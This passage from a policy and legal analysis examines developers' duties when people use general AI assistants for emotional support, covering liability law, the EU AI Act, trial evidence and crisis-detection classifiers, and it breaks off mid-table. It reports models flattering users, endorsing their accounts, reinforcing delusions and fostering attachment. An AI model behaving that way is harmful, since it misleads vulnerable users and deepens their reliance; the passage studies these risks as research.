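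The lack of a doctor also weakens the argument for leaving the use alone. The FDA tolerates off-label prescribing because it trusts a professional to judge what suits each patient, and nobody makes that judgment for Ruth. But a clinician would not solve every problem. *From “assistant” to “autonomous”* argues that when a language model supports a wrong answer with fluent but invented evidence, a clinician is less able than the developer to detect the error.

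### Why the knowledge proviso does not fit

Developers would like the protection of the knowledge proviso, since they know that many people use their assistants as Ruth does. The definitions in the 2021 rule, published in the Federal Register, exclude developers from that protection in two ways.

The proviso covers only medical products that a firm may lawfully sell for at least one use because they have met the FDA's requirements or are exempt from prior notification. The FDA's other category, "products unapproved for any medical use", expressly includes things sold for non-medical purposes, such as food and cosmetics. If the FDA's categories apply to a general assistant at all, it belongs in the second.

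The proviso also requires the product's users to be healthcare providers. The rule defines them as individuals whom a state licenses or otherwise authorises to prescribe, order, administer or use medical products in a professional capacity. Ruth, a bookkeeper, does not meet that definition. A developer could have an authorised product by obtaining clearance for one medical function, such as a questionnaire that screens for depression. The proviso still would not protect the developer when private users turned to that product for something else.

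A developer has no special protection when someone offers its knowledge as evidence of intent, though knowledge alone does not prove intent. Courts have sometimes given considerable weight to how customers use a product. In 1992, a federal court found that surgeons' gloves were medical devices, although the manufacturer denied that it intended them for medical procedures. Its only customer bought them solely for medical use. In a case about people selling balloons of laughing gas outside a rock concert, the court reasoned that, if the allegations were true, the sellers had no need to label or advertise the gas because the setting made its purpose obvious. A general assistant's purpose is much less obvious, since most of its users want help with something other than their feelings.

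Without the proviso, a developer loses a defence, so its duty is in principle stronger. This matters in practice only if the use is medical, and seeking support for sadness about a divorce is not a medical use because such sadness is not a disease.

Without a first approved use, developers also start with less knowledge about emotional support use than doctors have for most off-label prescribing. Doctors who began prescribing propranolol for migraine already knew its usual doses and side effects from heart patients. Developers have no such evidence from an earlier medical use, and they can learn little about how nightly conversations affect a lonely person from an assistant's record of improving CVs. This strengthens the case for studying emotional support use.

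### The product changes after release

Unlike the tablets in a patient's bottle, which stay the same, Ruth's assistant may run on a different model in June than it did in January. A developer that tested the January model for sycophancy cannot assume the results apply to the June model.

The changes may also affect liability. Strict liability for failure to warn covers only risks that were knowable at the time, which Groban takes to mean when the manufacturer made and distributed the product. For a drug, that date is fairly clear. But a developer arguably distributes its assistant again each time Ruth opens it, so the developer could not argue for long that a risk was unknowable at launch.

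Developers can also fix faults more easily. A drug company has to recall dangerous stock from pharmacies and homes, while a developer can replace a model for everyone at once. This strengthens the developer's duty to fix faults it knows about. But a sudden change can upset users who have become attached to the old model, as one of Vecchione and colleagues' participants did. Ruth might come back one evening to find the replies colder. A developer should therefore tell regular users before making a large change to the assistant's manner, which a drug maker rarely has to consider.

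### The developer can observe and alter each conversation

The judges in *Swayze* thought drug makers could not realistically supervise operating rooms. Developers have much more control, but in some drug and device cases a company representative was in the room. Bexis describes *Seavey v. Globus Medical* (2014), in which a patient complained that a representative's "calculated silence" had allowed a surgeon to use a device off-label. A federal court in New Jersey held that the manufacturer had no duty to intervene.

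So the ability to observe has not by itself created a duty when a surgeon was in charge. The developer's ability to observe matters more because no professional is making the decisions. When Ruth writes at one in the morning, the developer's system may be the only thing that can respond to signs of danger.

The law on therapists offers a different comparison. In *Tarasoff*, a California case from the 1970s, a patient killed a young woman after his clinicians had learned of his threats. The California Supreme Court held that therapists have a duty to protect potential victims from foreseeable danger. According to Lawfare, this duty can require more than a warning. Lior (2026) argues in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age* that a duty on AI firms to protect or warn would make their liability clearer. Her example is a user in British Columbia whose account OpenAI suspended in June 2025 because of concerning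 behaviour. After discussing the matter internally, the company decided not to notify the authorities.

The duty in *Tarasoff* protects other people from a patient, whereas the main danger in Ruth's case would be to herself. The therapists had also accepted a professional relationship and knew of the threats. A developer's software processes every message, but its employees read very few. The comparison therefore supports a duty to respond when the developer's own system has identified a serious danger more strongly than it supports a duty to predict every danger. Even a duty to respond would go beyond what courts have asked of drug makers. The ability to observe conversations also creates a privacy risk, because Ruth has a strong interest in employees not reading about her marriage.

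### Comfort is ordinary speech

A doctor needs a licence to prescribe drugs, but anyone may tell a friend that her divorce wasn't her fault. This difference favours developers. *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* raises the possibility that general models repeatedly follow a recognisable therapeutic pattern: they validate an emotion, name it, interpret the situation and invite the user to reflect. A friend might do all of that in one phone call, so the pattern alone is poor evidence that the assistant is providing treatment.

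The FDA answers free speech objections by saying that a company's words are only evidence of what a product is for. This answer works better for drugs than for AI assistants, because the words an assistant uses to comfort Ruth are themselves the product. In the Federal Register, the agency quotes a legal scholar's example of a hollow piece of glass with a bowl on the end, which is illegal drug paraphernalia only if someone intends it for that use. The glass exists separately from anything its seller says about it.

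A rule that required approval before an assistant could console someone would therefore restrict speech much more directly than drug rules do. This weakens the case for a general duty to seek approval or to prevent such conversations. It has less effect on the duties to study and warn about this use, which would still let the assistant discuss a user's divorce.

### Over-the-counter drugs, supplements and crisis lines

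Over-the-counter medicines are a better model for warnings than prescription drugs are, because people buy them without a doctor. A federal judge quoted by O'Hern contrasted prescription drugs with over-the-counter medicines, whose makers must warn the buyer directly. Makers can also state on the packet how much to take and when to stop and see a doctor. A developer could similarly advise Ruth to seek help if she felt no better after several weeks. But makers can give this advice because somebody has studied the medicine for a stated purpose. Nobody has established a safe or effective amount of emotional support from an assistant, so any nightly limit would be a guess.

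US law currently treats assistants more like dietary supplements than drugs. Companies can sell supplements without FDA approval and make certain claims about how they affect the body's structure or function. Claiming that a supplement treats a disease can cause it to be regulated as a drug, and wellness apps face a similar limit on their claims. The comparison describes the present gap in regulation better than it justifies it. A 2006 US law also requires supplement makers to pass reports of serious adverse events to the FDA, and a similar duty for assistant developers would help someone in Ruth's position.

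A crisis line offers comfort as well as emergency help, and the person who answers need not be a licensed therapist. Palmer and Schwan mention that Crisis Text Line, a US text-message service, gives priority to high-risk cases, so an organisation can give unlicensed support and still organise its work around danger. This is a good model for an assistant's crisis protocol but a poor one for Ruth's ordinary evenings, because a crisis line aims to get someone through an emergency, not to talk with them every night for months. A crisis line has also chosen this work, whereas the developer of a general assistant may have drifted into it, much as Ruth did.

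Ordinary product law fits Ruth's whole story best. It requires neither a prescription nor an approved use. The test is whether the developer should have foreseen what she did and made the product reasonably safe for it. Reed Smith's *AI Enters the Exam Room* suggests that plaintiffs could also bring the design claims from the existing chatbot suits against AI health tools. The main weakness of product law is that courts have only begun to apply it to chatbots. According to Etkin and Joralemon, the Florida case in which a judge treated Character.AI as a product settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. Product law also mostly applies after someone has been hurt, and it has no equivalent of the FDA's power to order a study.

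### European rules on intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act covers unplanned uses without assuming that a professional is involved. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" by what its provider states in instructions, promotional material and technical documents. This is narrower than the American test, which also includes design and circumstances. But the Act separately covers "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Although "misuse" is a harsh word for seeking comfort after a divorce, Ruth's conversations fit this category well if the developer never offered emotional support.

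The developer of a general assistant may not be able to keep the assistant's intended purpose narrow. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies particularly where the uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. This approach resembles American courts' suspicion of self-serving labels but goes further, because a developer could become responsible for a use by advertising its assistant as good for everything.

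The law firm DLA Piper (2026) argues instead that the user of a general-purpose system defines its intended purpose, and may take on the provider's obligations if the use is high-risk. That could make sense for a hospital that turns a general model into a diagnostic tool, but it makes little sense for Ruth. The Act excludes personal, non-professional use from its definition of a "deployer", and she could not carry out a developer's risk assessment anyway.

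The Act's strictest duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system can qualify if it falls under certain EU product safety laws, including the one on medical devices, and needs an outside assessment. It can also qualify if its use is on a list that includes recruitment and policing but not emotional support. Emotion recognition is on the list, but the Act limits that term to systems that use biometric data. An assistant that infers sadness from what Ruth types would not count, while one that infers it from her voice might.

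If a general assistant did count as high-risk, its developer would have to assess the dangers of foreseeable misuse and report serious incidents, including any death or serious harm to health that the system caused, even indirectly. The developer would also have to reassess the system after certain unplanned changes. These duties would protect Ruth, but the reason might be that employers could use the same assistant to rank job applicants, which has nothing to do with her divorce.

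Any such protection has yet to take effect. The draft says the EU has postponed the rules for listed uses to 2 December 2027 and those for regulated products to 2 August 2028. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

European liability law may help sooner. *Beyond Automation* describes how the EU is extending its product liability rules to software, including AI, though their effect depends on each country's law. Under the revised rules, courts consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it was defective. Someone harmed by an assistant could rely on these rules even if no regulator had classified the assistant as high-risk.

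## Does emotional support from a general assistant help or harm?

What a developer owes someone like Ruth depends partly on whether her conversations help her. Randomised trials suggest that a few minutes a day with a chatbot makes little difference to the average adult's wellbeing over a few weeks. There is much less evidence about people who talk for hours, people in crisis and teenagers, although many of the lawsuits concern them.

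Whether an assistant helps or harms depends on what it is compared with. The same conversation might be better than an evening alone and worse than an hour with a therapist. Most of the trials compare one way of using a chatbot with another, so they can't show whether people would be better off without one.

### A month of ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports a trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked. They measured loneliness, contact with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on any of these.

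Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it. It shows only that a month of personal conversations had no detectable effect on these outcomes compared with a month of impersonal ones. The trial also required only five minutes of use a day. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis left out those who skipped too many sessions or surveys, some of whom may have stopped because the conversations upset or bored them.

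Participants' preferences about whom to confide in did change over the trial. Before and after the four weeks, they said whether they would choose an AI, a human or both to discuss personal issues. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share choosing AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share choosing a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5%. Among people assigned to personal topics, the share choosing AI rose by 11.6 percentage points and the share choosing a human fell by 10.3. Neither changed much among those assigned to impersonal topics.

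Because the researchers assigned the topics at random, this is good evidence that personal conversations with ChatGPT make people more willing to have more of them. It doesn't show that participants stopped confiding in friends, because the question was about preferences, and topic had no significant effect on the trial's measure of contact with real people.

### Advice from GPT-4o

The UK's AI Security Institute ran a larger trial with a much shorter exposure. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited a representative sample of 2,302 UK residents for one 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. About 95% of participants answered a second survey two to three weeks later.

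Of those who had discussed a problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% had. But the advice did not improve their wellbeing, which was lower than the control group's immediately after the conversation, perhaps because they had just spent 20 minutes thinking about something painful. By the second survey, there was no difference between the groups.

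The 75.6% figure looks less striking given that 59.5% of the control group, who had discussed their hobbies, also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. The choice of control group also limits the conclusion about wellbeing, because if any friendly chat with GPT-4o improves people's mood, both groups would have benefited equally and the trial would have missed the effect.

### Warmth and attachment

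In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested whether a warmer chatbot makes people more attached to it. They altered the internal workings of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to produce five versions. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed interest in the user, while the coldest was formal and distant. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday, about either emotional or political topics. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

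Participants at first found the warm versions more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People using the warm versions also felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended, a sign of attachment that grew over the month even as the conversations became less engaging. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" separating from "liking", a pattern psychologists also see in addiction. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

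People assigned to emotional conversations relied on the chatbot 8.6 points more than those assigned to political ones, but rated it 4.3 points less helpful.

No company sells this altered Llama, so the results may not apply to ChatGPT or Claude. But the researchers also scored the warmth of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones tended to be warmer. The typical 2025 model was about as warm as Llama turned roughly a quarter of the way up to its warmest setting. Attachment was strongest at moderate settings, so ordinary assistants may be close to the level of warmth that produces the most attachment.

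A newer trial at Google DeepMind suggests that repeated conversations affect how close people feel to a chatbot, and how useful they find it, more than the chatbot's access to personal information does. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The chatbot had access to earlier conversations for some participants, answers to a long questionnaire for others, and neither for the rest. All participants used a chatbot, so some of the changes in closeness and perceived usefulness could have come from taking part in a study.

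The safeguards in these trials may make chatbots look safer than they are. In a pilot, Akbulut and colleagues found that their model sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, and they changed its instructions before the main trial. Luettgau and colleagues filtered every reply for harmful advice. Both precautions were right for research on people, but people who use chatbots at home don't have them.

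### ChatGPT against no chatbot

The best evidence of benefit comes from a small trial. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 147 adults to three groups for three weeks. Sixty talked to ChatGPT (mostly GPT-4o) three times a week about whatever was bothering them, 44 used ChatMind, an app built for therapy, and 43 used no chatbot.

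On a standard 27-point depression questionnaire, the ChatGPT group improved by about 2.5 points more than the group without a chatbot (0.44 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.82). Trials of psychotherapy for depression often find a similar effect, but 2.5 points is less than the 3.3 that researchers commonly treat as the smallest change that matters to a patient. The groups did not differ significantly on a second depression scale, an anxiety scale or a wellbeing scale.

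This result should be treated with caution. The researchers had not planned a formal test of ChatGPT against no chatbot, and they did not adjust for the number of comparisons they made. Dropout was high, at 37% according to the paper's text and 52% according to one of its tables. Participants knew which group they were in, most already favoured AI therapy, and none were receiving psychiatric treatment. People who volunteer to try a chatbot but don't get one may also report feeling worse out of disappointment.

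The result is still worth testing in a larger trial. If it held up, an improvement of this size at almost no cost would be valuable to people who would otherwise get no help.

### Why the Therabot trial does not transfer

Varadarajan and colleagues cite the 2025 randomised trial of Therabot, the Dartmouth chatbot, among studies showing that chatbots can deliver psychological treatment under controlled conditions. ChatGPT is just as fluent, but that does not mean it works too.

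But experts had fine-tuned Therabot for treatment, which means they trained an existing model further on suitable material. Nobody has done the same for ChatGPT as a whole, since it also has to write code and plan holidays. A trial also controls how people use the product. Varadarajan and colleagues note that people use self-directed mental health programmes far less in ordinary life than in trials. With a general assistant, overuse is at least as likely as underuse, because nothing stops a person from talking to it all night.

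Trials of purpose-built products also have weaknesses. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports that people who used an app called Flourish felt more positive, less lonely and closer to their community. The trial did not compare Flourish with another app, so attention and expectations may explain some of the improvement.

The trial by Kuta and colleagues is the only one of these to compare a therapy product directly with a general assistant. ChatMind users improved by 2.7 points on the depression questionnaire, almost the same as ChatGPT users. This could mean that designing a product for therapy adds little, but the trial was too small to rule out a moderate advantage for either product.

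### A chatbot or a stranger

Many studies have found that people rate supportive messages from AI above those from humans, sometimes even doctors. In most of these studies, the raters did not know who had written the messages and could not choose the source. Shi and colleagues ran two experiments in which people did choose.

In two experiments, researchers asked US adults whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human, then randomly assigned them to one regardless of their choice. The conversation lasted five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, and the humans were other participants told to be supportive. The analysis covered 944 people.

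Participants who had chosen AI and got it rated the conversation well above conversations with a human. Those who had wanted a human but got AI rated it about the same as a human conversation for empathy and enjoyment, but were slightly more satisfied with it. Another language model judged the AI's replies equally empathetic in both cases, so the difference was in how people received them. This suggests that claims about AI's superior empathy apply mainly to people who already like the idea of talking to AI, and that an assistant is a poorer substitute for people who turn to it only because they can't reach anyone else.

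A single conversation also affected later choices. Of those who had talked to an AI, 70.1% said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human. But the human was a stranger who had five minutes to type, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a friend, a partner or a therapist might have produced a different result.

### Clinic patients in a crisis

The volunteers in these trials were mostly not in crisis. In *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, Diel, Weber and colleagues (2026) surveyed 812 psychotherapy outpatients who were seeking treatment at a university hospital in Essen, Germany. Of these, 245 had consulted a chatbot about their mental health, and most of those had used ChatGPT.

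The patients' overall rating was mildly positive, averaging 59 out of 100. But of the 121 who had used a chatbot in what they considered a personal crisis, 82 (68%) said it had not helped. Developers often cite constant availability as an advantage of chatbots, and it matters most in a crisis, when these patients were least satisfied.

The survey could overstate the failure rate, because someone whose crisis passed after a good conversation with ChatGPT might never have come to the clinic. A rating of "not helpful" doesn't mean the conversation was harmful, and the survey did not measure whether anybody's condition had changed. The results are still evidence against assuming that a chatbot is an adequate substitute for a crisis line.

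The patients' comments describe harm that can occur even when the assistant makes no mistakes. Four people had used a chatbot to count calories or plan weight loss, including one who mentioned having bulimia. Others repeatedly asked whether a physical symptom meant a serious illness. Accurate answers would be useful to most people, but they can help sustain an eating disorder, or relieve health anxiety only briefly and so encourage the next question.

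### Heavy users

In the OpenAI and MIT trial, the people who chose to use ChatGPT most did worse on all the outcomes. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* reports that these "power users" sent about four times as many messages as the control group. OpenAI also ran an automated analysis of nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions alongside the trial. Fortune (2025) suggested from the two studies that ChatGPT might be making its most loyal users lonelier.

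The trial didn't randomise how much people used ChatGPT, so its finding about heavy use is only a correlation. Loneliness may lead people to use it more, and heavy use may also leave them less time for other people. The correlation can't show whether this second effect occurs. The experiment with warm and cold versions of Llama is better evidence that a chatbot can increase attachment, but its participants talked for ten minutes at most.

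Heavy use is therefore better treated as a sign that someone may need help than as proof of what caused the problem. This sign is still useful to developers, who can see how much each person uses the product but not why.

### How the models reply

Researchers can also study the replies themselves, which is quicker than following people and involves no risk to them. *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?* (Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues, 2026) summarises the best-known warning, which came from a 2025 study. The study found that language models showed stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence and responded inappropriately in critical situations, for example by reinforcing delusional thinking. The larger and newer models of 2025 had the same faults, but developers have since replaced those models.

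Tests of more recent models mostly cover everyday distress. In June 2026, *Therapeutic Functions in Large Language Model Responses to Emotional Disclosures* tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 54 invented messages about ordinary emotional difficulties. Nearly 90% of the 162 replies validated the user's feelings, and two-thirds explained what the feelings meant or where they came from. Only about a third invited users to reflect for themselves. Claude did this in roughly two-thirds of its replies and Gemini in fewer than a tenth, so models need to be assessed separately. The messages didn't include suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, so the results can't show whether these models still have the dangerous failures of 2025.

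A reply can also be kind in tone and still unhelpful in substance. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, collected almost 3,000 Reddit posts in which people vented or asked for advice, and had a version of GPT-5.6 answer each one three times: with no special instructions, as a close friend and as a licensed therapist. Two other language models then scored the replies for three things:

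- soothing, such as telling users that their feelings make sense
- reframing, such as suggesting another way to see the situation
- endorsing, such as agreeing that the other person was to blame.

The model was more soothing when it played either a friend or a therapist. As a friend, it also endorsed more and reframed less, while as a therapist it did the reverse. But ordinary people rated the replies from the different roles as about equally helpful and desirable. They also noticed only 60% of the endorsements that two clinically trained raters had both identified.

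If a developer trains a model on what users like, users' ratings may not reveal that the model agrees too readily. The tests covered only the first reply, and agreement isn't always a fault, because sometimes the other person was to blame. But Chi and colleagues give a practical reason to be careful with assistants that can play a friend, since a user who asks for a friend may get less disagreement without noticing.

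Pleasing people may conflict somewhat with being honest with them. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies in which experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular advice on Reddit. GPT-4o beat the later GPT-5 on every measure except sycophancy.

### How sycophancy might feed delusions or reliance

Suppose a man begins to suspect that his colleagues are spying on him. He describes some odd looks at work and asks an assistant whether he is right to be worried. It replies that his instincts deserve attention. He returns the next day more confident, with more examples, and the assistant builds on what it accepted before. A friend might grow alarmed or bored, and would eventually disagree. The assistant may never disagree, and the man comes to feel that someone clever and impartial has confirmed his suspicion.

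The evidence is stronger for some steps in this argument than for others. Models sometimes endorse a user's account of events, and users often fail to notice. Akbulut and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that agreement affects people. In work by Cheng and colleagues, sycophantic advice made people less inclined to act considerately in a conflict. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, repeated exposure to such advice lowered people's satisfaction with human company.

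Those two experiments provide some evidence that sycophancy increases reliance. So does the month-long ChatGPT trial, in which people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. But that link is only a correlation, and validating a feeling, as good therapists routinely do, is different from endorsing a false belief.

Nobody has shown that sycophancy causes delusions. For *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*, Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) searched five databases and found 119 relevant articles. Only seven concerned what the press calls "AI psychosis", and they mostly propose ways it could happen. The reviewers point out that case reports and untested allegations in lawsuits aren't representative and don't prove cause. Someone who is becoming psychotic may talk to a chatbot obsessively because of the illness,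 just as people in earlier decades formed delusions about radio and television.

Seven mostly theoretical articles and a set of lawsuits are a weak basis for saying that ChatGPT makes healthy people psychotic, and they may not even amount to the "reasonable evidence" that drug law requires for a warning. They more strongly support saying that an assistant shouldn't agree with delusions, because the mechanism is plausible and the potential harm is severe.

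### Averages and rare harms

A trial can find no average effect even if a product seriously harms a few people. If one of the 2,028 people in the month-long Llama trial had fallen from the top of a 100-point wellbeing scale to the bottom, the average would have dropped by only 0.05 points. A small trial may include no such cases. Kuta and colleagues reported no safety incidents among their 147 participants, but the true rate could still be as high as about 2%.

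Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants in the GPT-4o advice trial, or about 1%, would have received at least one potentially harmful reply during a 20-minute conversation. If the risk were the same every night, a person who talked to the model nightly for three months would have about a 58% chance of receiving one. That figure is only illustrative, because newer models may do better, most such replies would probably do no damage, and a person in severe distress might receive many more of them than an average volunteer. But it shows why a low rate per conversation is not very reassuring for someone like Ruth.

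The opposite mistake is to blame the product for every tragedy among its users. OpenAI's estimate of how many people discuss suicide with ChatGPT indicates how many may be in danger, but not how many of them ChatGPT has endangered or helped. Some may be alive because of a conversation with it, and those cases won't appear in lawsuits.

User satisfaction is also not enough to determine whether emotional support from an assistant helps or harms. People in the trials followed advice that left them no better off, and became attached to chatbots they found less and less engaging. When users say a conversation comforted them, that is good evidence that it did, and comfort is worth something in itself, but it isn't evidence that they will be less depressed in a month.

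### Who may gain, and compared with what

The trials support different conclusions depending on what the chatbot is supposed to replace.

| Compared with | Trial | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Kuta and colleagues | A modest improvement on one of two depression scales |
| A chat about hobbies with the same model | Luettgau and colleagues | No lasting difference in wellbeing |
| One conversation in a month | Kirk and colleagues | No discernible health benefit from daily use |
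| A supportive stranger | Shi and colleagues | Higher ratings, but only from people who had chosen AI |
| A friend or relative | None of these trials | Unknown |
| A therapist | None of these trials | Unknown |

The people most likely to gain are adults with mild symptoms who feel comfortable talking to a machine and would otherwise talk to nobody. The first row is the relevant comparison for them, and the evidence there is encouraging but limited. The case for keeping access open relies mainly on this group.

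The same conversations could leave someone worse off if they replace a good friend or effective treatment. The shift in preferences after a month of using ChatGPT is a reason to worry about this, but these trials didn't measure whether people cancelled therapy or saw less of a particular friend because they used ChatGPT.

The people most likely to be harmed are those whose illness makes agreement or reassurance dangerous, such as people with delusions, eating disorders or severe health anxiety. People in crisis may also lose time with an assistant that doesn't help them. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, former psychiatric inpatients reported the most harmful chatbot behaviour. Trials tend to exclude these people, so average results from healthy volunteers are a poor guide to their risk.

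The largest gap in the evidence is on teenagers. These trials recruited adults, and in several the average age was around 40, so they can't show whether months of conversation with ChatGPT would help or harm a 16-year-old like Adam Raine.

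## Can developers detect the use and its dangers?

A developer can give extra protection to the users most at risk only if it can identify them. Detection involves three tasks. The first is recognising emotional support use, such as telling a conversation about a divorce from one about a spreadsheet. The second is recognising acute danger, when someone may be about to harm themselves or is losing touch with reality. The third is recognising emotional reliance, which requires noticing over weeks that someone is giving up friends, sleep or work for the assistant.

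Developers already measure how common emotional support use is, and they can do so without monitoring particular users. When Anthropic estimated that 2.9% of Claude conversations were affective, it needed only a total, so mislabelled conversations mattered little as long as errors in both directions roughly cancelled out. It also did not need to know who the users were. Acute danger and reliance are harder to detect because the developer has to be right about a particular person.

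### How a classifier works

The usual tool is a classifier, which Anthropic describes as a small AI model that scans active conversations. Developers train it on examples that people or other models have labelled. It then scores each new piece of text, and a score above a threshold chosen by the developer triggers a response, such as displaying a helpline number.

A lower detection threshold catches more people in danger, but it also flags more people who are fine. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its system had failed to block some content because the classifier rated it as less serious than it was. The company said it was adjusting the thresholds.

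Anthropic's classifier also flags fiction about suicide and self-harm, which is reasonable because people sometimes present their own troubles as a character's, as one woman in Kwesi and colleagues' interviews did. But a novelist may then see the same banner as someone in despair.

### Indirect language and long conversations

Suppose Ruth, the bookkeeper, types "I can't do this any more" at one in the morning. She probably means that she is tired if she has spent the past hour on a tax form, but she could mean something much worse if she has spent it discussing her divorce. A classifier that processes only her latest message can't distinguish between these cases.

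Older models varied in how they responded to even unmistakable statements of danger. Shah and colleagues had four licensed therapists write messages that would require a therapist to stop and assess the danger, then sent them one at a time to six models from 2025 or earlier. Claude named the risk in every reply and Gemini in 83%, but ChatGPT, Grok and Llama did so in fewer than half. ChatGPT expressed concern in every reply, though, so it may still have detected the danger.

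Most people express distress less directly. Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that rates technology for families, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI using teen test accounts. It reported "missed breadcrumbs" on all four, signs of distress that the chatbots overlooked, often because they looked for a physical explanation or followed a side issue.

Longer conversations are harder too. In Anthropic's tests from late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that showed clear risk, but in only 86% of scenarios with several messages. The older Opus 4.1 scored 97.2% and 56%. The two tests used different scenarios, so length may not explain the whole difference. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025, in a passage quoted by the AI Incident Database, that in long exchanges "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", so a system could recognise the danger and still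 reply badly.

Signs of danger can also be spread over separate conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes OpenAI's "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier worrying conversations. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time, and ChatGPT uses them only if a serious concern comes up again. In tests involving suicide and self-harm, OpenAI reports that safe responses improved by 39% across several conversations and by 50% within single long ones. It didn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many failures remain.

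In OpenAI's evaluations, these notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some notes must contain errors. A user who doesn't know about a mistaken note can't correct it.

Crisis alerts can miss severe cases. Becker's Behavioral Health's *ChatGPT Health missed suicide-crisis alerts in high-risk cases* describes a study in which alerts sometimes appeared in lower-risk scenarios and failed to appear in some higher-risk ones. Developers have also concentrated on suicide and self-harm, and researchers at Northeastern University found that companies had not extended the same protections to most other conditions, including eating disorders and bipolar disorder. The clinic patient with bulimia who used a chatbot for weight loss might not have triggered any of these protections.

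### Reliance that builds over weeks

No single message shows emotional reliance. OpenAI looks for signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. But a developer sees only what happens on its own product, so it won't know that a user has stopped phoning her friends unless she mentions it.

The developer knows how often she talks, for how long and at what hour. These are weak signs on their own, because a programmer with a deadline may also be using ChatGPT until three in the morning. They are more informative when combined with what she writes and how both have changed since January. Safety summaries don't do this, because OpenAI has limited them to self-harm and harm to others.

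A developer could also ask users a short question every few weeks about whether they are spending time with other people. This would probably be more accurate than inferring it from chat logs, at least for users willing to answer. Some responses don't require a diagnosis. For example, ChatGPT may suggest a break after extended use, which only requires measuring how long the user has been chatting.

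### How many users show signs of crisis

OpenAI published the best-known estimates in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
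| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The same person can appear in more than one row. For suicide, the share of users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. News reports often say that these 1.2 million people "discuss suicide", a broader description than OpenAI's.

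To produce the figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing each kind of conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how much of ChatGPT's traffic matched. It called this an initial analysis and warned that small changes in method could alter the results considerably. It did not publish the error rates of its measuring system. A weekly count also can't show whether the same people seem reliant from one week to the next, which matters for a problem that develops slowly.

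Psychiatrists and psychologists also compared more than 1,800 replies from different models. They agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time about whether the replies were desirable. This doesn't measure how well clinicians can identify users in danger, though it is sometimes taken that way. If experts disagree about roughly a quarter of replies, a developer can't expect to train a model to a standard that all of them would accept.

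OpenAI doesn't seem to have updated the estimates since. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no new rates. In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the October 2025 data. If the rate for suicidal planning has stayed the same, that is now about 1.35 million people a week. But OpenAI has replaced the model several times, so the rate may have changed.

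### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do

All three companies' crisis protocols begin by referring the user to a helpline, but only OpenAI describes a system for alerting anyone else. The table is based on OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), Anthropic's published formal protocol, and *An update on our mental health work*, by Google's Jones Bell and Richardson (2026).

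| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
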